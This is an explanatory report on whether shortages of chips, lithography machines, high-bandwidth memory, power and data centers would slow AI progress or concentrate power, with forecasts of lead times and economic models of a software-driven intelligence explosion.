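# Whether physical bottlenecks on AI would give humans more time or concentrate power

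## What are AI's physical bottlenecks, and what is disputed about them?

A physical bottleneck on AI is a limit on its progress that comes from things people have to build or supply, such as chips, chip factories, memory, data centers and electricity. In 2026, AI companies wanted more of several of these at once than suppliers could deliver, and a new chip factory takes years to open. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about what the shortages will do. Some expect them to slow AI enough for safety work to catch up. Others expect them mainly to benefit whoever already holds the chips, the power supply and the leading labs.

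Both views rely on uncertain forecasts. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider three outcomes plausible up to 2030: AI progress could slow (for instance, because data or energy runs short), continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically as AI starts to speed up AI research.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. People measure it in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs, or in chips. Because chips differ in speed, people usually count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia processor. A chip that can do twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these numbers, estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20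 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were operating.

Better software gets more out of the same chips, so researchers also speak of effective compute. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If a new training method reaches the same level of capability with a third of the operations, the efficiency gain is 3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of GPT-2 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. Training compute grew about 10,000-fold between them, and four years of software progress at 3x a year multiplies that by about 80, so effective compute grew nearly a million-fold. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run bring the figure closer to ten million.

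The software factor is much more uncertain than the hardware one. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 3x to 60x a year. The two factors may not be independent. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training came from innovations whose benefits grow with the compute a developer uses. If that is right, a chip shortage also slows part of what looks like software progress.

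### From the lithography machine to the power plant

Nvidia's B300 chip came to account for most of the AI computing capacity that Nvidia sold. Nvidia designs the chip, and other companies manufacture it. OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites estimates that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for graphics processors used in AI. Nvidia's engineers depend on specialized design software, a market in which three firms (Cadence, Synopsys and Arm) have more than 60%. Nvidia's strongest competition comes partly from its own customers. One of them, Google, held more compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs for itself.

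The B300's circuit patterns are so fine that printing them onto a silicon wafer takes a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes such machines. Nikon and Canon also build lithography equipment, but neither has a working EUV product. This makes EUV lithography a chokepoint, meaning a stage of the supply chain with few suppliers and no ready alternative. ASML planned to build at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, 36% more than the year before, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine*. But in October the company warned that its planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026).

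The machines go to chip factories, or fabs. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of revenue from all contract chipmaking at 72.5%, with Samsung second at 5.9%. The processor part of an AI chip leaves the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships.

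Slow data delivery holds back a fast processor, so each B300 also carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). TSMC then packages the processor and memory together, mounting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The wiring is dense enough for the two to exchange data at full speed, which ordinary packaging does not allow.

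Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. AI companies can therefore get more processor production by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but their use of packaging and HBM can grow only as new capacity is built. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the main bottleneck moving from packaging in late 2024 to memory during 2025, with processor production expected to tighten next. Processor production was tightening by mid-2026, when TrendForce found that customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity on the two generations of technology that most AI chips use.

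The finished chip goes to a data center, most likely one owned by a hyperscaler. The hyperscalers are the few very large owners of data centers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Epoch AI estimates that they hold 71% of the world's AI compute. The frontier labs, the companies or divisions that develop the most capable models, often rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google's and Meta's labs are part of companies that own very large numbers of chips.

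The last bottleneck is electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates that AI chips equivalent to just over 15 million H100s would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, before counting cooling and other overheads. Many developers want to generate this power with gas turbines, whose supply is also concentrated in a few firms. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power hold two-thirds of the market for gas plants under construction, according to GreentechLead's *GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Power lead gas turbine market*. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, lists their order backlogs as 116, 69 and 35 gigawatts. AI is only one cause of these backlogs. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security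 demand* (2026) reports delivery times of five years and also mentions energy security and the need to back up renewable power.

### The delay claim and the concentration claim

The argument that physical bottlenecks would delay dangerous AI is that more capable AI has so far needed more compute, and adding compute requires things with long lead times, meaning a long wait between deciding to build them and being able to use them. For a while, a frontier lab can increase its compute faster than the global supply grows by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five labs with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the global stock tripled. A lab's share cannot grow forever, and once it stops growing, the lab's compute can grow only as fast as the world's.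 On the safety argument, each year before dangerous systems exist gives more time for alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably do what people intend, and for governments and outside auditors to build up oversight.

Scarce hardware would delay AI very little if AI systems could improve AI software quickly on existing chips, but the research groups closest to this question regard it as open. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team surveyed the literature, ran small-scale tests and found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is some evidence that scarce hardware would slow software progress too. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a roughly 50% chance that software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating once AI does all the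 research, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

The argument that bottlenecks concentrate power starts from the same shortage. When supply cannot expand, some orders go unfilled, and the customers with the most money or the oldest contracts tend to be served first. The four big chip designers took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center from its competitor xAI, plus part of another, for up to $15 billion a year, which few other buyers could afford. According to Forethought, if AI takes off through software alone, whoever has the most chips and the best algorithms might get furthest first, and power could end up in one country or even one company. But Forethought also expects power to spread more widely if progress requires new chip technology and new factories, because many more firms and countries would then have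 something the leaders need.

Both claims can be true, since one concerns when dangerous AI arrives and the other concerns who controls it when it does. A memory shortage could delay every lab by a year and put the smaller ones out of business in that time. Both claims could also be false if, for example, someone published a training method that made every chip a thousand times more productive, because scarce hardware would then do little to slow the leaders or keep others out.

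### Three things "more time" can mean

A shortage might delay a given capability, lengthen the interval between one capability level and the next, or extend the front-runner's lead over its rivals. People often conflate these effects, but one can occur without the others.

Suppose, for simplicity, that capability depends only on effective compute. The leading lab starts with 1 unit of compute, which grows tenfold a year. At 100 units it reaches level A, say AI that does much of AI research, and at 10,000 units it reaches level B, AI far beyond human ability. A rival starts with a tenth as much compute, which grows at the same rate. The table gives the results in years.

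| Scenario | Leader reaches A | Leader reaches B | Interval from A to B | Leader's lead at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| All growth stops for the first year, then resumes | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Everyone's growth drops to 3.2-fold a year when the leader reaches A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Only the rival's growth drops to 3.2-fold a year, from the start | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The one-year freeze delays levels A and B by a year and changes nothing else. Researchers get an extra year with today's systems but no extra time to study level A before level B arrives. With the later slowdown, level A arrives on schedule, but the time between A and B doubles. The leader's lead also doubles, even though the rival still has exactly a tenth of its compute, because a tenfold gap now represents two years of growth instead of one. In the last row, the frontier does not slow down, and only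 the leader gains time.

Real progress will be less regular than this. If software improves much faster once AI does the research, the time from A to B could shrink to months even while chips are scarce.

The longer lead could both give humans more time and concentrate power. A lab that is four years ahead would have time to stop and test its systems, but it would also have four years in which no competitor could match it.

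### What "concentrated power" can mean

Concentration is easiest to measure by market share, and ASML has 100% of the market for EUV machines. But a company's income can rise while its market share falls. SK Hynix's share of DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM, fell from 39% to 25% in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint Research. The whole market grew by 385% over the same period, so the company's sales roughly tripled.

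OpenAI and Anthropic have all or much of the control over the best models, even though they rent most of their hardware from companies that compete with them. ASML has no control over those models, despite the money it earns from its monopoly.

People who worry that bottlenecks will concentrate power mostly fear that AI will let a company or government act without the consent of rivals, regulators or voters. High market shares are weak evidence of that ability, because the firms that hold them depend on each other. Nvidia needs TSMC and the memory makers, TSMC needs ASML, and ASML needs optical parts from a Carl Zeiss subsidiary. A chain of near-monopolies can leave several firms able to block the others but none able to act alone. This would change if one actor gained control of several stages, or got so far ahead with the chips it already had that it no longer needed the rest of the chain.

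### Shortages and deliberate limits

Memory ran short in 2025 because demand grew faster than factory capacity. Governments can also restrict compute on purpose, and the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shows both kinds of constraint. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI. New US export controls then effectively closed that market, and American chip designers' growing orders absorbed the supply. A small American designer may therefore be unable to get HBM because it is sold out, even though the export controls don't apply to it.

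Compute governance regulates AI through its chips, chip-making machines and data centers. Besides export controls, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes proposed training-compute thresholds above which developers would have to report a training run, submit to monitoring or possibly abandon the run.

A deliberate limit can in principle target the most dangerous projects, whereas a shortage affects whoever is poorest or last in the queue, however careful they are. Almost everyone involved in a shortage also has a reason to end it. Large customers, for example, have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. In a shortage the missing chips do not exist, but under a rule that only restricts their use, chips can pile up, creating a compute overhang that would let progress jump once the rule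 lapsed.

Software progress weakens both kinds of limit, since each chip does more every year. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that eventually a developer might train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Software progress may itself depend on compute, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If so, a limit tight enough to restrict their experiments would also slow the progress that weakens it.

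## How long will the shortages last?

The wait for more compute depends on how much of it a buyer wants. A lab that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days, but if labs want more chips than the world's factories can make, they have to wait for new factories. Epoch AI estimates the lead time at each scale of investment:

| What a lab needs | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
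| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The dollar figures are what a lab has invested in compute by the time each step becomes necessary, not the price of the fab or data center. Upgrading a fab takes two years because the machines, many of them from ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and adjust them until most of the chips they make work. TSMC expected its Arizona fab to take about three years to build, and permits and preparation can add more time.

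As scale grows from $30 million to $300 billion, or four tenfold steps, the lead time rises from nothing to between four and five years. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is therefore that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They are more likely to fund a tenfold one, see what the resulting AI earns, and then decide on the next. Longer lead times therefore slow growth by allowing fewer rounds of investment per decade. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that lengthening lead times would delay this to 2035.

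Epoch AI is confident about the direction of this effect but much less sure of its size, and thinks it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months. xAI built Colossus, a data center with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when it would typically take two years. A lab can also keep its training runs growing for another year or two after growth in its total compute slows, by moving chips from other work.

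Investors have since been willing to spend more than this account suggests. J.P. Morgan expected large hyperscalers to spend $697 billion on data centers in 2026, according to Construction Dive (2026). That spending brought the longest waits forward, because all the labs depend on the same few fabs, which ran out of capacity without any single lab having to reach $300 billion.

### Are chips or power scarcer in late 2026?

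In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he had asked the cloud companies what was holding them back. They told him they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, which quotes the exchange, blames TSMC's caution. The company's investment barely grew after 2021 and fell in 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT was setting off a rush for chips. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, but a new fab takes two to three years to build. Wei expected the money to add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and a little in 2027, and hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 or 2029.

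By October, TSMC had sent a team to inspect electricity supply and data center sites in the US. It concluded that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for power, construction and its customers' finances, and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. But Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

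A week earlier, the Bloomberg column *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) described nearly the opposite problem. It quotes Morgan Stanley analysts as saying there are "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". It cites as evidence that half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground, and that US developers would be short of about a third of the electricity they need through 2028.

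#### Half of which projects?

In the first number, "announced for 2026" means due to open in 2026, regardless of when the announcement was made. Bryant takes the figure from Currence, a market intelligence firm. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a July Currence report covering 777 sites with 190 gigawatts of planned capacity. About 16 gigawatts of that was due in 2026. Builders were working on 5 gigawatts, and the other 11 showed no visible progress.

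Sightline Climate (2026) had published the same totals in March, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) had reported the 11 gigawatts in February. The October claim is therefore probably based on a count from the start of the year. In that count, 11 of 16 gigawatts is almost 70%, not half. The "half" seems to come from the upper end of the forecast published with it, that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be delayed past the end of the year.

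SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center forecasts, rejects the claim that half of the US data center capacity planned for 2026 has been canceled. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report that satellite images show more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. They say most of the unstarted projects had only been announced, by newcomers without financing, a grid connection or equipment on order. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of what North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 by only about 1%.

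SemiAnalysis has a product to sell, but its method of checking sites one by one is better than adding up announcements. The two counts also conflict less than the headlines do. Sightline's analyst told Axios that data center additions hit a record of nearly 6 gigawatts in 2025 and that 2026 was on track to beat it. Developers can deliver only half of what they announced and still build more than ever. The Goldman Sachs estimate cited in The Week's *Data centers* (2026), that half of planned capacity may get built in the near term, is also a share of plans.

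#### Morgan Stanley's power gap

EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) explains the second number, a gap of 32 gigawatts by 2028, or 34% of the power that developers need. The gap could reach about 72 gigawatts by 2029. Morgan Stanley estimates how much power the chips it expects companies to sell would draw, then subtracts the power supply it expects. That supply already includes the obvious workarounds. 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* lists about 19 gigawatts of gas turbines and engines at the data centers and 6 gigawatts of fuel cells.

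A gap calculated this way will probably never appear in full, because customers who expect no power can order fewer chips or install them abroad. Amazon's managers say they typically buy servers only a few months before a data center opens. The calculation does show that the expected chip sales would require more power than the US is expected to supply. In November the same bank estimated that only about 5 gigawatts of US capacity was likely to slip into 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity* (2026).

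Epoch AI estimates that about a fifth of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. Normal installation time could explain most of this, because the world's stock of computing power was tripling every year, and at that rate a delay of two and a half months between sale and switching on would leave a fifth of it idle. Finished servers waiting for electricity would be a better sign of a shortage, and Oracle may soon have some. Its 1.3-gigawatt site in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028, after regulators restarted the approval of a transmission line.

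On balance, chips were still a tighter constraint than sites worldwide in late 2026. If sites had run out first, customers would have started postponing chip orders. But in October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to about 44% and kept its investment plan at $60–64 billion, which was higher than in January, as 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*. High-bandwidth memory, scarce since 2025, also limited the number of finished chips.

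In the US, though, power and buildings were close behind as bottlenecks. According to 卜, in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, Nvidia had guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's rent to help one developer build data centers. A chip company would be unlikely to do that if its customers had plenty of places to put chips.

### Will compute growth slow after 2028?

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk, predicts that the very fast growth of compute since 2022 will end around 2028 and that a sharper slowdown will begin around 2032. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.

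The first slowdown comes from lithography. Transistors no longer shrink much between generations, so each new generation adds less computing power per wafer than it used to. Newer processes also need more passes through an EUV machine per wafer. As a result, the amount of new compute the world can make each year would grow little faster than the number of EUV machines.

The second slowdown comes when old chips need replacing. Even if factories stop expanding, the total stock of compute keeps rising for some years, because each year's chips add to those already running. Eventually the large batches from the late 2020s wear out or become obsolete, and new chips mostly replace old ones.

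To illustrate the timing with made-up numbers, suppose yearly chip output doubles until it reaches 100 units in 2028, and each chip runs for five years. The table shows what happens if output then stays flat, and how fast the stock of working chips would grow if output rose by 20% a year instead.

| End of year | Stock if output stays flat | Growth of that stock | Growth if output rises 20% a year |
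|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 194 | 100% | 100% |
| 2029 | 288 | 48% | 59% |
| 2030 | 375 | 30% | 43% |
| 2031 | 450 | 20% | 34% |
| 2032 | 500 | 11% | 27% |
| 2033 | 500 | 0% | 20% |

The stock stops growing five years after factories stop expanding if output then stays flat. If output keeps rising, the stock eventually grows at the same rate as output.

Limited chip production is a separate reason to expect the first slowdown at about that time. AI chips made up only about 12% of advanced processor production in 2025, so their output could grow roughly eightfold by taking capacity from phones and laptops. If AI chip production triples every year, it will use up that capacity in about two years. Better chips and new fabs would extend this period, but after that AI could no longer grow by taking capacity from other products.

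One objection from readers of the post was that Nvidia has better chips planned through 2028, along with denser memory and new packaging. The author replied that these chips are still made of silicon from the same machines. This answers only part of the objection. Using the same machines does rule out the easy gains that came from shrinking transistors, but a better design can still get more useful work from the same number of them.

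Another objection was that Google and Chinese companies would fill any gap Nvidia left. Google's chips wouldn't help much, because Google, like nearly every AI company, depends on TSMC. A second contract chipmaker would help more, and Technology Magazine's *TSMC and the Battle to Cope with Surging AI Chip Demand* describes Intel as a possible way to relieve the pressure. But moving an advanced design to another manufacturer takes years, because the chip has to be designed and validated almost from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns*. Intel would also need to buy EUV machines from ASML, like everyone else.

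The most persuasive reply is that investment responds to price. TSMC could not meet demand in 2026 because it had invested too little in 2023 and 2024, and it has a strong incentive not to repeat the mistake. It invested $41 billion in 2025 and planned to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect $75–90 billion in 2027. It has nearly 25 projects under way, including an extra fab in Tainan due to start production in the first half of 2028.

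Contract chipmakers have reason to expand cautiously. Nearly all of their costs are fixed, so a fab that opens into a slump loses money for years. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said careless investment would be "a big disaster" for the company. Stratechery argues that this caution shifts the risk to the hyperscalers, which lose sales when they can't get enough chips, and that only a serious competitor would make TSMC build faster.

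These replies make it unlikely that growth will stop altogether in the early 2030s, but they give much less reason to expect the recent pace to continue. If chip output rose by 36% every year, in line with ASML's planned increase in EUV machines for 2026, the stock of compute would eventually grow by 36% a year too, compared with about 200% in 2025. Some slowdown after 2028 therefore looks likely unless AI changes how factories get built. The post's author expects robots to do that eventually, and also gives a 50% chance that AI takes off by 2032, before the sharper slowdown.

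### Which waits can money shorten?

Money is most effective at relieving the shortage of data centers. xAI saved time on Colossus by converting an existing warehouse. In New Jersey, a developer building a site for the cloud company Nebius promised the first 50 megawatts in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that it took ten or eleven, which is still fast for the industry. Once a building has power, filling it with chips takes months, if the owner can get them.

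Heavy equipment, such as gas turbines, takes years to get. By mid-2026 GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric had sold out their main lines of electrical equipment for the next three to four years. Makers of bushings, a small part without which a large transformer can't ship, were quoting three to five years. Buyers commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue for on-site generators, which gets them a generator sooner but makes other buyers wait longer. Manufacturers are responding to demand by adding capacity, but slowly. Hitachi Energy announced an American plant in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Fabs also take years to build. TSMC has brought its second Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027, but it had already finished the building.

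Connecting to the grid takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Rich developers avoid this wait by generating their own power or by building where connections are quicker. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) found that waits had shortened in parts of the US and that developers were still drawn to Texas and the large grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic.

Skilled labor is harder to add. Top electricians on data center projects reportedly earn $750,000 a year, but in the short run high pay mostly moves electricians between sites. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) describes strained local labor markets, which have delayed other construction projects. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimates that the country needs over 140,000 more skilled workers by 2030. It also estimates that the current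 workforce can install only about 10–20 gigawatts of gas power a year.

Money has the least effect on permits. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to pause data center construction, mostly in places where few companies wanted to build. Opposition matters more when it targets a specific project. The developers of Project Jupiter, an Oracle site in New Mexico, first planned to power it with gas turbines, and the state's review of the air permits drew about 7,155 public comments. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, which also need gas. The state refused to let a gas pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle had told investors that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects 2029.

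US power and advanced chips are both likely to stay scarce until at least 2028, but companies have more ways around the power shortage than around the chip shortage. They can build in other countries, and Morgan Stanley has already cut its forecast of the US share of the world's compute from 60% to 55%. The most advanced processors depend on the same scarce EUV machines wherever the data center is.

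## Can AI improve fast without more hardware?

Even a long chip shortage would give humans little extra time if AI could keep improving quickly on the chips labs already have. This could happen through a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then does more of the research. The loop needs no new factories, and a lab can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that such a loop could outweigh the tendency of research to get harder over time. Economists have since tried to measure whether it would.

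*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's existing chips could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, while frontier labs employ thousands. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day, and a model working on research tasks produces about 500,000 tokens in the equivalent of a human workday. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI stopped using those chips to serve customers.

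### When does the loop speed up?

Adding researchers may not speed up progress, because people find the easy improvements first. Economists summarize this with the returns to software research, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling total research makes the software 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as efficient, so the lab can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but 2.3 times as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 13% less time than the last one. If r is 0.8, the number of researchers grows only 1.7-fold while the work still doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is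 above 1.

Researchers estimate r from past growth rates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of frontier labs about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings a year against 1.24, which makes r about 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Erdil and colleagues:

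| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when labs' compute was growing very fast. Chan and colleagues point out that r may be lower for a lab whose supply of chips has stopped growing, which is the case that matters here, because some efficiency gains depend on growing compute. Other biases push the estimates down. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat a brilliant researcher as equivalent to some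 number of ordinary ones.

If r is well above 1, software progress could accelerate quickly. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives an r of about 1.4, and assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as today. Chan and colleagues also assume that AI does all of the research and that neither data nor compute for experiments limits progress.

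Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI does all the research and instead lets it take over tasks gradually. Progress then accelerates only if two things improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of research each chip yields on those tasks. If only the research per chip improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If AI only learns new tasks, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work. Both improved fast enough in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and research per chip was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too poor. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which is the main reason to doubt that software progress can accelerate without more hardware.

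### How much can extra researchers do without extra compute?

AI research relies heavily on trial and error, and the trials run on chips. To work out how much this would hold back a lab with unlimited AI researchers, economists use a standard production function, which they normally apply to a country's capital, labor and division of income:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labor, both human and AI. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The parameter ρ sets how easily compute and labor can substitute for each other.

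If compute (K) and labor (L) both equal 1 today, the pace of software progress (Y) is also 1. If compute stays at 1 while the lab adds AI researchers, then with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2 the formula becomes Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × L^−0.2)^−5. With 1,000 times as much labor, L^−0.2 is about 0.25, and the pace is about 10 times today's. As labor grows without limit, L^−0.2 approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^−5, so software can't improve more than 32 times as fast as it does today, however many AI researchers the lab adds.

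The table shows the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, for other values of ρ:

| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 96 | 5,033 | No limit |

When ρ is strongly negative, the scarcer input limits progress, and extra researchers add almost nothing. As ρ approaches zero, the ceiling rises steeply. At zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling, although each extra researcher still helps less than the last. When ρ is positive, labor could in principle replace compute altogether.

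The value of ρ makes little difference when AI multiplies research labor by ten, but a large difference when AI multiplies it by 1,000 or more. A lab with a few thousand staff would be roughly in that range if it had 20 million AI researchers.

Even a low ceiling would allow fast progress by human standards. At 5.7 times today's pace, a year's worth of software progress would take about nine weeks, and at 32 times it would take 11 days. A lab couldn't sustain this for long on fixed hardware, though, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and extra researchers could no longer make up for that.

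A chip shortage would also slow progress more near the ceiling than it would now. With ρ at −0.2, halving a lab's compute today would slow its software progress by about 30%. If the lab had unlimited AI labor, the same cut would slow progress by 50%.

### Is compute a strong brake or a weak one?

Epoch AI concluded that an acceleration driven only by software would fade before it had made AI even ten times as efficient. It knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where economists have measured how easily factories swap workers for machines. Their result corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which in the table limits progress to less than six times today's pace.

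Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that studies of manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. These studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital changes about twofold, whereas automated research might change it many thousandfold. They also count workers without allowing for workers who become smarter or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

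Davidson also expects labs to change how they do research. Over long periods, economies behave as if ρ were close to zero, perhaps because people eventually invent production methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. In a factory this takes years or decades, but fast-thinking AI might reorganize a lab's research in days or weeks. It could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, or concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for existing models. Compute would be a hard limit only if all these routes depended on it.

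Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs reveal what works at that scale, and that the compute these experiments need doesn't fall relative to the runs themselves. Davidson answers that progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though such experiments became scarcer because training runs grew faster than the world's AI compute. Labs also hired far more researchers over the decade, which weakens this evidence because the extra researchers could have hidden a growing bottleneck.

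Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, which made it seem implausible that progress would top out below ten times today's pace. Although he thinks a lack of hardware would slow progress only weakly, he puts the chance that software alone raises effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year at only 10–40%.

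#### What if labs are already short of one input?

One reader objected that Davidson and Epoch AI both set α to 0.5, which assumes that 1% more compute would help a lab today exactly as much as 1% more labor. The ceiling equals α^(1/ρ), so it depends heavily on this assumption. With ρ still at −0.2, the ceiling is 1.7 if α is 0.9 and 100,000 if α is 0.1.

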